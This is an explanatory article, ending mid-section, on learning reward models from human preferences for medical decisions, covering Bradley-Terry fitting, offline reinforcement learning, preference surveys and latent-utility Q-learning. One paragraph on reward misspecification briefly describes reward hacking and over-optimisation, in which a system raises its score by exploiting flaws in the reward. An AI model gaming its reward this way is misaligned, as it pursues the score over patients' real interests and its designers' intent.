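# Reward models learned from human preferences in medical decisions: combining patients' goals with clinical data

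## What is a reward model, and what changes when the decision is medical?

A reward model is a function that scores how good an action or an answer is. Researchers fit it to people's judgements, usually choices between two options, and then train a second system to produce actions or answers that score well. The method is best known for its use in training chatbots. In medicine, researchers have tried it and similar methods on drug doses in intensive care, diagnosis, the allocation of donor organs and language models that answer health questions. Little of this work has been tested with patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of the wider field, found that most studies develop a treatment rule from past records and stop there.

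A decision from cancer care shows what such a score is for. Some people with advanced head and neck cancer cannot take cisplatin, the chemotherapy usually given with radiotherapy. They can have radiotherapy alone or with another drug, docetaxel. A trial at Tata Memorial Hospital in India randomised 356 such patients between these two options. The review *Treatment Considerations for Patients with Locoregionally Advanced Head and Neck Cancer* reports that 50.8% of patients were alive after two years with docetaxel, compared with 41.7% without it, and that severe side effects were more common with docetaxel. *Definitive radiotherapy versus radiochemotherapy with weekly docetaxel*, a German commentary on the same trial, reports that severe mucositis, a painful inflammation of the lining of the mouth and throat, affected 49.7% of patients on docetaxel and 22.2% of the others.

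So a doctor can tell a patient roughly what each option leads to, but neither of them can learn from the trial how bad a raw mouth is compared with dying. With docetaxel, two-year survival was 9.1 percentage points higher and severe mucositis was 27.5 points more common. If only these two outcomes counted, the break-even would be 9.1 divided by 27.5, or about 0.33. A patient who cares less than a third as much about avoiding severe mucositis as about being alive in two years should then take the drug, and one who cares more should not. This calculation is crude because it ignores how long the soreness lasts and everything that happens after two years. A larger trial would give more precise estimates of both differences, but it would not show which side of the break-even a given patient falls on.

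Patients differ on whether they put quality of life or a longer life first. *Living longer or living better* (Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 survivors of head and neck cancer at a German hospital. By the study's scoring, 53.0% put quality of life first, 21.8% put a longer life first and 25.2% had no clear preference. Answers to individual questions were less clear-cut. About 61% mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a hard treatment for even a one per cent better chance of living longer, and about 46% could imagine side effects so bad that they would refuse treatment and die sooner. Most were free of tumours when they answered, so they were not facing the choice. *Quality or quantity of life?* (Aleixo, Ani and Sedhom, 2025) surveyed 181 cancer patients aged 65 or over at diagnosis, of whom 82 put quality of life alone first and 99 did not.

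### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that collect the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) applies its terms to intensive care with little change. The *state* is the patient's condition at one moment: age, other illnesses, vital signs and the latest blood results. An *action* is what the doctor does next, such as ordering a test or changing a dose. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over time. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, though it can take in far more detail about the individual patient. The *reward* is a number, and the system is trained to maximise its total over the whole trajectory.

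Statisticians worked on the same problem before deep learning, under the name *dynamic treatment regimes*. A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules, one for each stage of care, for choosing the next treatment based on the patient's history. An oncologist who changes the drugs based on how the tumour responded to the last round is informally following one. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies that used reinforcement learning to find such rules or to tailor treatment in other ways.

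Researchers have often set the reward by hand. Liu and colleagues describe a study of blood sugar targets in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which the reward was +100 if a patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. Another team, working on drug prescriptions, used +15 for survival and −15 for death at hospital discharge. Both schemes give the same reward for a survivor who walks home and one who leaves on dialysis.

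*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward a system receives and what people want. In Zhao's examples, a reward for short hospital stays also encourages sending people home too early, and a reward for taking medicine as prescribed is earned whether or not the medicine helps. A policy can be optimal for such a reward and still be bad medicine. Reward hacking, where a system raises its score by exploiting such a mismatch, is one result. Frommeyer and colleagues note that a pure survival reward leaves out tolerability, cost, ease of compliance and quality of life. Designers can add terms for all of these, but each term needs a weight, which is a judgement about what matters. Zhao therefore wants studies to vary the weights as a main analysis. If a small change in them produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and have not yet found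 a best treatment. Learning the reward from people's choices is an attempt to base the weights on something other than the designer's judgement.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games from people's choices between video clips a second or two long. They asked for comparisons because, in some tasks, people found it easier to pick the better of two clips than to score a single clip.

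The fitting itself is simple. Researchers collect pairs of options and record which one a judge preferred. They choose a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a description of an option and returns a single number, its score. The Bradley–Terry model then turns two scores into a prediction about the judge:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

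Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. When r_A − r_B is 0, the probability that the judge prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3. Training adjusts the function to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice, averaged over all pairs. The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred option scored one point higher, 0.69 when the two tied and 1.31 when the preferred option scored one point lower, so confident mistakes change the scores most.

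Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but it can matter for a patient, because the scores have no zero point below which a treatment is worse than none. The model can rank a treatment against no treatment only if "no treatment" was among the options that people compared.

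Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley-Terry formula was made for ranking players who meet many times, whereas in reward modelling a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to use features that many answers share. If options with less pain tend to win, the model gives a higher score to a new option with less pain, even in pairs that nobody has judged. This generalization can fail for patients unlike any in the data.

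*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to the records of 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and graded the course of illness from 1 (a rapid and perhaps avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). Stays with higher grades counted as preferred to stays with lower ones. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and defined its score as the sum of the rewards at those steps. Each reward depends on 48 clinical variables and on the doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Comparisons between whole stays therefore yield a reward for each dosing decision. However, no patient or doctor compared any two stays. As a check, three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries and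 agreed with the language model about as closely as they agreed with each other, so the score reflects what doctors write about recovery.

### What the fit takes for granted

Sun and colleagues state the assumptions under which the formula describes human judges. Each option has one fixed true value. Each judge sees that value plus a personal bias, and the differences in bias are drawn at random from a single distribution that is the same for every question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that preferences must be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and warns that real data often violate such assumptions. Together, these assumptions mean that all judges share one scale of value and that any disagreement between them is error.

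Some disagreement between raters comes from mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%, however large the gap in scores. This adjustment doesn't account for raters who disagree because they want different things.

Doctors seem to disagree partly because they weigh values differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither recommendation won more than 70% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit to those votes would put the two options at most 0.85 points apart, which looks like a near tie. But the votes and fitted scores would be the same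 whether every physician was torn or half were sure of one answer and half of the other. The researchers also estimated how heavily each physician weighed four ethical principles. For 11 of the 25, the weights differed detectably from equal weights, a result that noise alone would rarely produce. How much of the split comes from values remains uncertain, because each physician answered each case only once and the researchers designed the cases to divide people.

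### Training a policy against the scores

Once trained, the reward model replaces the human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, the system writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of that drift, so a larger β keeps the system closer to its starting point. Without a limit of this kind, the system can over-optimise, producing answers that score highly but that people would not like.

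A chatbot is usually rewarded for one answer at a time, but a treatment policy makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the patient's state at the next, so training has to account for the total reward across the series. Christiano and colleagues also worked with sequences of decisions. As their system improved, people compared clips of its new behaviour, and the researchers used these comparisons to refit the reward model. They found that continually collecting new judgements stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

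### What medicine changes

Hospitals may not give patients random doses of vasopressors to see which trajectories a panel prefers, so medical researchers mostly use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from past records without trying new actions on patients. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a simulation study based on one centre's records, gives safety and ethics as the reasons. It also notes that the learned policy may differ so much from what clinicians did that its estimated performance deserves little confidence.

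When doctors almost never chose a treatment, the model has so little evidence that its estimate of the treatment's value is a guess. Zhao notes that even millions of records can contain almost nothing about a rare action in a rare state. One remedy is to forbid such actions. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* limits its system to intensities of herbal treatment that doctors had prescribed, and still presents the resulting policy as a hypothesis for trials. Another remedy is to use an algorithm that penalizes actions that rarely appear in the records, as Tan and colleagues did.

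Neither remedy deals with the reasons behind the treatments in the records. Doctors treat the sickest patients differently, which can make a good drug look lethal. In an invented example, a drug cuts deaths from 60% to 50% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% among mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and to 10 of 100 mild ones. In the records, 45.5% of treated patients die and 15% of untreated ones do, so a system that took these figures at face value would learn to withhold a drug that helps both groups. Comparing similar patients solves the problem as long as the records contain whatever the doctors saw, but Zhao points out that in intensive care they often do not. Even a perfectly fitted reward model would not correct the error, because it scores how good survival is, and the error is in the estimate of what brings survival about.

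Medical outcomes also come late. If the only reward is survival at discharge, every earlier dose earns zero, and the algorithm must infer from the final result which of many decisions deserve credit. Rewarding early signs of improvement gives quicker feedback but can favor the wrong treatment. Frommeyer and colleagues mention treatments that have no immediate benefit but, in combination, help patients more than a single drug that works at once. A wrong dose can also harm a patient permanently, whereas a developer can retrain a chatbot that gave a poor answer. Zhao therefore argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence.

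The person who compares treatments is often a clinician rather than the patient who will live with the result. In a study of metastatic pancreatic cancer, *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, clinicians' preferred treatment largely matched the wishes of patients who wanted cancer drugs, but matched much less often when patients wanted supportive care only, which suggests that doctors lean towards treating. Yet the systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* found that patients generally valued health benefits more than physicians did and accepted more risk of side effects for them. These findings need not contradict each other, because the pancreatic study left out most patients for whom supportive care was plainly the right course, and the review covers many cancers, with results that vary from study to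 study. Together, they show that no constant correction would turn doctors' scores into patients' scores.

### Where a medical reward comes from

Designers can draw on measured outcomes, patients' values or clinicians' judgements, each of which provides different information. Others can check outcomes such as deaths, organ function or days on a ventilator, but these measurements don't determine how much each outcome should count. The same was true of the results of the docetaxel trial.

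Patients' values supply the weights, which researchers estimate with surveys and structured interviews, but a patient can know exactly how much she dreads mucositis without knowing how likely it is. Mentioning her values to a system is also not enough. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models, and their responses acknowledged the patient's stated values in every relevant trial, but their recommendations did not change in proportion to them. The paper used only a few patient cases and describes its statistics as exploratory. It suggests that changing the reward model may work where rewording the prompt does not.

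A clinician who prefers radiotherapy with docetaxel has guessed how the treatment will affect survival and side effects, and has weighed those effects against each other. Her preference is quick to collect, but the guess and the weighing are hard to separate. She may believe the drug works better than her colleagues think, or she may mind a sore mouth less than her patient would. A new trial ought to change her preference in the first case but not in the second, and a reward model fitted only to her choices does not record which case applies.

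## How are people's preferences about health measured?

A clinician's recommendation reflects both values and guesses about what a treatment will do. Survey researchers try to measure values separately by describing the possible outcomes of each option and how likely each outcome is, then asking people which option they would choose. If respondents understand and accept the description, their choices should depend only on their values.

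*A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho, Saha and colleagues, 2016) sorts quantitative methods for measuring patients' preferences into four groups. In structured weighting, people rank or score outcomes directly. Health-state utility methods assign a number to how good it is to live in a given condition. Stated-preference methods estimate weights from choices between hypothetical treatments, and revealed-preference methods use the choices patients make in practice. Choosing a method is a judgment based on the question, the budget and how much researchers already know about the treatment.

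### Gambling with health and trading years

In the *standard gamble*, an interviewer asks a woman with severe, permanent back pain to choose between living with the pain and taking an imaginary treatment. The treatment restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer changes p until the woman finds the two options equally good. Death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, so the treatment has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If she is indifferent at p = 0.8, life with the pain has a utility of 0.8.

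The *time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the pain. If the answer is seven, ten years at utility u equal seven years at utility 1, so u is 0.7. Both methods give a scale with a fixed zero, unlike a reward model fitted to comparisons. A condition someone considers worse than death gets a negative utility.

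In this example, the woman gave the same pain two different values, and the gap is large enough to change a decision. Suppose a surgeon offers her an operation with a 75% chance of full health and a 25% chance of death. She should refuse if living with the pain is worth 0.8 but accept if it is worth 0.7.

The two answers can differ without either being a mistake. The standard gamble also reflects her attitude to risk, and someone who dreads gambling with her life will demand a high chance of success even if the pain is hard to bear. In the time trade-off, she gives up the last three of the ten years, which may matter less to her than the next few. If each year counts 5% less to her than the one before, her answer of seven years implies a utility of 0.75. If each counts 10% less, it implies 0.80, the same as her standard gamble result.

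The standard gamble is probably the better guide for the operation, because the patient faces nearly the same choice in both. The time trade-off is closer to deciding whether to take a drug that eases pain now but shortens life later. Either method's result partly reflects the patient's attitude to risk or time, so a designer who uses it in a reward may apply that attitude to a different kind of decision.

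### Choosing between described treatments

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between described treatments instead of giving numbers. Researchers first decide which features of a treatment to describe, usually after interviewing patients and looking at what trials measure. For a painkiller, they might use four levels of relief, four levels of risk and two ways of taking the drug. That makes 32 possible treatments and 496 possible pairs, too many to ask anyone about, so they select a small set of pairs in which the features vary independently. If the stronger drug were always the riskier one, they could not separate how much people value relief from how much they dislike risk. Researchers can also offer "no treatment" as an option to supply the missing zero point.

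The analysis gives each treatment a score, V, which is a weighted sum of its features. In the simplest case, V = b₁ × relief − b₂ × risk. The logit model then predicts the choice between two treatments:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with V in place of r, and researchers fit the weights in the same way. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as a link between the answers researchers can observe and the preferences they can't. A discrete choice experiment is in effect a small reward model that uses a short sum instead of a neural network, so anyone can read the weights.

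Suppose the fitted weights are 0.3 per point of pain relief and −0.6 per percentage point of serious risk. A drug with four points of relief and a 1% risk scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. A drug with two points of relief and a 0.5% risk scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that people will choose the stronger drug 57% of the time.

The amount of risk people would accept for a given benefit is a more useful result. One more point of relief adds 0.3 to the score, and each additional percentage point of serious risk subtracts 0.6. The average respondent would therefore accept up to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 percentage points of additional risk for each point of relief. For three points of relief, the maximum acceptable risk is 1.5 percentage points.

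This ratio is more stable than the weights themselves. Tired or confused respondents choose more erratically, which shrinks all the fitted weights. If both weights halve, to 0.15 and 0.3, the predicted share choosing the stronger drug falls from 57% to 54%, but the acceptable risk is still half a point. Ratios are therefore better than weights for comparing patients with doctors, or one country with another.

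A single ratio can still mislead. The formula implies that ten points of relief would justify a risk of five percentage points, but if no treatment in the survey had a risk above 3%, that figure is an extrapolation. The ratio is also an average. If half the respondents would accept nearly a full percentage point of risk per point of relief and the other half almost none, an estimate of half a point matches neither group. With a large enough sample, researchers can estimate separate weights for groups that answer differently. Even so, Ho and colleagues note that preference studies generally can't be used to infer what an individual patient prefers. A reward built from survey weights can serve as a starting point for a new patient, but someone still has to ask about her own preferences.

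Two other methods measure each person's weights more directly. In the *threshold technique*, the researcher makes one treatment riskier step by step until the respondent switches to the alternative, which shows the highest risk she will accept. In *swing weighting*, the respondent imagines a treatment with the worst level of every feature, picks the improvement she would want most, and scores the others relative to it.

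### The weight-loss device study

In 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discrete choice experiment it had sponsored on devices for treating obesity. The respondents were 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30. According to FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016), they came from an online panel designed to represent the US population, and the researchers sampled across BMI bands to get precise estimates for both heavier and lighter people. The researchers also interviewed patients face to face while drafting the questions. The devices in the survey differed in the type of surgery, the restrictions on diet, how much weight a person would lose and for how long, the improvement of related illnesses, and the risks of death, side effects and hospital stays.

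The researchers grouped respondents by how much risk they would tolerate and built a calculator from the preference weights. The calculator can find the smallest weight loss that would make a device's risks acceptable, or the highest risk of death that would be acceptable for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant respondent would accept a 0.01% risk of dying (1 in 10,000) in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years. *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions* (2013), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, adds that the calculator was an Excel tool and gave confidence intervals for its results.

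The FDA soon had a use for it in reviewing the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to reduce appetite. The main trial randomised 239 people to the active implant or a sham. The agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, reports that after a year the active group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the sham group 15.9%. The trial had aimed to show an advantage of at least 10 percentage points and found 8.5. It also missed its second effectiveness target, for how many patients lost a fifth or a quarter of their excess weight. It met its safety target because 3.7% of the active group had serious adverse events related to the device, the therapy or the implant procedure, against a limit of 15%.

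An FDA advisory panel nevertheless voted 6–2, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks, The Hospitalist reported. The agency approved the device in January 2015, citing the panel's advice, the trial and the preference survey, according to The Hospitalist. RTI International, the research organisation that ran the survey with the FDA, calls this the first time a patient preference study affected the approval of a new device. Because the agency cited all three together, we can't tell from its decision whether it would have approved the device without the survey.

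A rough calculation shows how far the survey could support the approval. The trial's patients had an average BMI of 40.9, and the trial defined ideal weight as a BMI of 25, so about 39% of their body weight was excess. Losing 24.4% of that excess therefore means losing about 9.5% of body weight, close to the 10% a risk-tolerant respondent wanted. However, the sham group lost about 6%, so the pulses account for only about 3 percentage points. The main result also covers one year, whereas the survey example assumes five.

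The risk of death is even less certain. No patient in the trial died, but only 157 people received the active implant, so the true death rate could be as high as about 2%, nearly 200 times the rate in the example. Regulators got a threshold from the survey, but they had to judge from other evidence whether the device met it.

### The FDA's current guidance

In March 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on patient preference studies with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*. The studies remain voluntary, and the guidance does not bind the agency or the public. The 2016 version dealt mostly with the decision to approve a device. The new one also covers earlier and later stages, from permission to begin a clinical study to enforcement action against a product already on sale.

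Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, a law firm's commentary, describes two cases from the guidance. In one, a manufacturer used the threshold technique to ask 142 patients whether they would accept the added risk of home dialysis without a caregiver present. The FDA then cleared the machine for use alone. In the other, a survey of parents set the main measure of success for a trial of ear tubes for children. The commentary adds that the FDA still has a limited record of relying on such evidence.

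Some of the guidance's technical advice would also help designers of medical rewards. The FDA may not rely much on a study that leaves out a key benefit or risk, and for good reason, since the analysis gives an omitted outcome a weight of zero. Hand-written rewards can go wrong in the same way. The guidance also warns against extrapolating beyond the levels that respondents saw. Its advice to exclude cost suits a regulator, which has to judge safety and effectiveness, but a patient choosing a treatment may have to pay for it, so a reward for use in a clinic might need to include cost.

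### How far can the answers be trusted?

Giving respondents the facts separates their values from their guesses only if they understand the facts as the researchers meant them, and wording alone can prevent this. The FDA cites an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More people chose surgery when told it had a 90% survival rate than when told it had a 10% death rate. The two descriptions give surgery identical features, so a logit model must assign them the same score and predict the same choices. When choices differ anyway, the fitted weight for survival depends partly on the wording, and surveying more people won't remove this effect.

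Misunderstood risks distort the results more predictably. Some respondents convert percentages into "low", "medium" and "high". If they treat both 1% and 2% as "low", their choices barely differ between the two, and the fitted weight for risk is too small. In the painkiller example, a risk weight of 0.3 instead of 0.6 would double the acceptable risk per point of relief, from half a percentage point to a full one. People who had not understood the risk would appear willing to accept it, and a policy trained on their answers would choose riskier drugs.

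To make risks easier to understand, the FDA's 2016 guidance recommends giving the chance of both harm and no harm, such as 20% and 80%. It also recommends using the same denominator throughout and showing absolute risks, because "twice the risk" could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 0.001% to 0.002%. A survey can show the same risk side by side as a percentage, a count such as 20 in 1,000, and a grid of 100 small figures with two coloured in. Pretests with patients show which formats confuse them. Respondents who fill in a survey by themselves should first complete a tutorial and a quiz.

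The order of the exercises can also affect people's answers. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave both exercises to 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. Half started with one and half with the other, which lets researchers check whether a difference between the two methods is only an effect of which came first.

Researchers can also check the answers after the survey. If the survey includes a pair in which one treatment is better in every respect, they can count how many people pick the worse one. They can also run a scope test, which checks whether people react more strongly to larger risks and would catch respondents who treat all small percentages alike. According to the 2013 abstract on weight-loss devices, its data passed a scope test. These checks are much less effective at detecting framing effects, because someone swayed by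 the word "survival" every time will still answer consistently.

### Asking again

Another test is to ask the same people the same questions again later. *Taxonomy of Patient Preferences* (Kuperman, Nanji and colleagues, 2023), a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a systematic review that found low validity and reliability overall among methods for eliciting preferences. Better methods existed, but they were often too demanding for routine care.

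People sometimes answer the same question differently even when their values haven't changed, and the logit model predicts how often. If a person chooses A with probability P on each of two occasions and the answers are independent, the chance that the answers match is P² + (1 − P)². When one option scores one point higher than the other, P is 73% and the answers match 61% of the time, so a person with stable values would reverse about four in ten such choices. The answers match 79% of the time with a gap of two points and 91% with a gap of three.

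These retest figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, but they give a baseline for judging real measurements. A match rate of 75% would be poor for easy questions and suspiciously high for hard ones, where respondents may be remembering their earlier answers. A more informative test is to estimate each person's acceptable risk from many questions on both occasions and compare the two estimates. People also change their answers about which of two patients should get a kidney, where a single answer could decide who is treated.

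A retest a few weeks later will miss the most important change, becoming ill. Kuperman and colleagues give the example of a cautious patient who turns down a therapy with serious side effects while her outlook is good but wants it once her prognosis worsens. She may weigh benefits and side effects just as she did before, but the therapy now offers her more, or the alternative is worse. A survey that described both situations could have predicted the switch. In other cases the preference itself seems to change. People who tell a researcher that they would decide on treatment alone may want a relative with them when they are actually ill. Another review that the report cites found that the stability of preferences about end-of-life care varied considerably. The report suggests asking patients to review their recorded preferences regularly, and lists events that might prompt a change, such as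 having children, losing a job or a change in health.

Members of the general public have to imagine an illness that patients live with, so the two groups may value it differently. Someone who has never had dialysis may think mainly of what she would lose, while a patient has had time to adapt, or may have forgotten what full health was like. Suppose, hypothetically, that the public gives life on dialysis a utility of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. A treatment that spares someone ten years of dialysis is then worth four healthy years by the public's figures and two by the patients'. A treatment that keeps a dialysis patient alive for ten more years is worth six by the public's figures and eight by the patients'. The choice of whom to survey therefore favours either prevention or longer survival, and better survey methods cannot make that choice neutral.

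### Preferences that are not trade-offs

Utilities and choice experiments cover only a part of what patients want from their care. Kuperman and colleagues reviewed 168 publications and consulted 17 experts and patient advocates to draw up a taxonomy for designers of decision-support software. They define preferences broadly, as the relative desirability to patients of different structures, processes, outcomes or experiences of care, and sort them into six domains:

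- personal characteristics, such as a patient's name, pronouns and language
- communication, including how and how often the clinic gets in touch
- access and care experience, such as where care takes place and who provides it
- engagement, meaning how much patients want to know, who should decide, and how far they want to manage their own condition
- data, meaning who may see health records and for what purpose
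- healthcare services, which include prevention, test results, treatment and care at the end of life

The methods in this section mostly deal with the last domain. But the fourth domain can determine whether a measured trade-off is useful, because some patients want their doctor to decide for them and others want a relative involved. Standard tools exist for a few of these preferences, such as a short scale for how much control a patient wants over decisions. Most of the others are recorded as free text in health records, where software may not find them.

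Some preferences also can't be represented as weights in a sum. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and a dying patient may have signed an order against resuscitation. If a system maximises a weighted sum, a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring the refusal, and the system would recommend the transfusion. The designer therefore has to enter the refusal as a limit on what the system may do.

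## How can one patient's priorities be combined with trial data?

After a patient has refused some treatments, the remaining ones usually differ on several outcomes. A trial can estimate how well each treatment does on each outcome for patients like her. The simplest way to include her priorities is to multiply a treatment's estimate for each outcome by the weight she gives that outcome and add up the results.

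Suppose treatment A scores 0.6 on pain relief and 0.4 on function (how well she can move and work), and treatment B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If pain relief has weight w and function has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

A: 0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w

B: 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

The totals are equal when w is two thirds. A patient who gives pain relief a weight of 0.7 should get A, which scores 0.54 for her against 0.52 for B. A patient who gives it a weight of 0.5 should get B, which scores 0.60 against 0.50 for A. The threshold is above one half because B scores 0.4 higher than A on function but only 0.2 lower on pain relief.

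The sum is easy to compute once w is known, but nobody can observe w directly. Long-term illness also requires a series of decisions, and the best first treatment depends on which treatments the patient will be offered next.

### Reading weights from a questionnaire

Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) argue in their lecture slides that asking the patient for w would be convenient but isn't feasible without special training for patients. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* that patients find it hard to state such a combined goal unless researchers have a high-quality instrument for eliciting it.

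Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, instead treated the weight as a hidden quantity that shows up in a patient's answers to ordinary questions. They borrowed the idea from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. Each patient has a hidden number h, and the probability that she answers yes to a question is

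P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × h)))

Each question has its own a, which sets how often people say yes overall, and its own b, which sets how strongly the answer depends on h. A standard bell curve then converts h into a weight between 0 and 1. If h is −1, the treatment's effectiveness gets a weight of 0.16 and freedom from side effects gets 0.84. If h is 1, the weights are reversed.

Some questions are much more informative than others. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) lists the values of a and b for ten simulated questions. For the most informative one, the chance of a yes rises from 16% at h = −1 to 99% at h = 1, so a yes multiplies the odds of h = 1 over h = −1 by about six. For the least informative one, the chance rises only from 56% to 64%, so a yes multiplies those odds by about 1.1.

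Researchers estimate a and b from everyone's answers, then estimate each patient's h from her own. But the answers alone don't determine which end of the scale means caring about effectiveness, because the predicted answers would stay the same if every h and every b changed sign. Researchers therefore have to choose the sign of b for at least one question in advance, or use other data to determine the direction.

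Butler and colleagues' method handles a single decision between two treatments and asks the patient yes-or-no questions. It predicts the outcomes of each treatment from the patient's characteristics and answers, then recommends the treatment whose predicted outcomes have the higher weighted total.

### From one decision to several

Zhong, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables*, added a second decision and made survival one of the outcomes. Their method, SAPP-Q-Learning, is meant for chronic illnesses such as kidney disease and weighs survival against quality of life. It has to allow for incomplete survival times because many patients are still alive when a study ends. If a patient is alive at the end of a three-year study, researchers know only that she survived for at least three years. Recording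 her survival as exactly three years would understate the benefit of the treatments that keep people alive longest.

Latent Utility Q-Learning, or LUQ-Learning, by Zitovsky and colleagues, handles any fixed number of decisions and outcomes. Before each decision, researchers record the patient's condition and her answers to questions about preferences. Together with all her earlier data and treatments, these make up her *history*. At the end they measure a list of outcomes, Y₁ to Y_d, such as pain, enjoyment of life and activity. The patient has hidden weights w₁ to w_d, which are never negative and add up to 1. Her utility is

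U = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_dY_d

The method can use several kinds of evidence about the weights. Patients can choose between two described outcomes, as in a discrete choice experiment, or rank the outcomes. Their satisfaction with treatment is also evidence, because the model assumes that satisfaction rises with the weighted total. For example, a patient who is very satisfied even though her activity has declined as her pain has eased probably cares more about pain than activity. Researchers specify a separate formula for each kind of answer, so they don't have to put the answers on a common scale.

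Each patient's weights stay the same across all stages. This is a strong assumption, since people's priorities can change when they become ill. Zhong and Wang's method instead estimates a new h at each stage.

### Separating the weights from the outcomes

To choose a treatment, LUQ-Learning needs the expected value of U given the patient's history. It gets this from two separate models:

expected U = (expected w₁ × expected Y₁) + … + (expected w_d × expected Y_d)

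The expected weights depend on the patient's history, and the expected outcomes depend on her history and the treatment. This factorisation lets one team model the questionnaire and another model the trial's outcomes, each with whatever technique suits its data. A hospital could improve the questionnaire without refitting the outcome model.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities don't vary together. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore assume *sequential preference independence*, which means that, given the patient's full history, including her answers, her hidden weights provide no further information about which treatment she received or how she would do under any treatment.

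An exercise programme for back pain could easily violate this assumption. Suppose half the patients give function a weight of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, with the remaining weight on pain relief, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish them. The first group do their exercises and reach 0.8 on function, while the second group skip them and reach 0.2. Both groups reach 0.5 on pain relief. The average weight on function and the average result are both 0.5, so the factorised formula gives the programme a value of 0.50. Its true average value is 0.62, because the patients who gain more function are also the ones who value it more. Under the formula, a drug that scores 0.55 on both outcomes would look better than the programme, although it is worse on average.

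A questionnaire that separated the two groups would solve this problem, because the independence assumption would hold within each group. Under the rule, the first group would then get exercise, which is worth 0.77 to them, and the second would get the drug, because exercise is worth only 0.47 to them.

The assumption can also fail because of how doctors choose treatments. A doctor may learn that a patient dreads side effects and choose a milder drug without recording why. Randomising treatments prevents this, but it doesn't solve the exercise problem, because patients still decide how much effort to put in.

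### Working backwards

*Q-learning* estimates how good each treatment is for a patient with a given history, assuming that every later decision is the best available. LUQ-Learning applies it with weighted outcomes as the goal. With two decisions, it works as follows:

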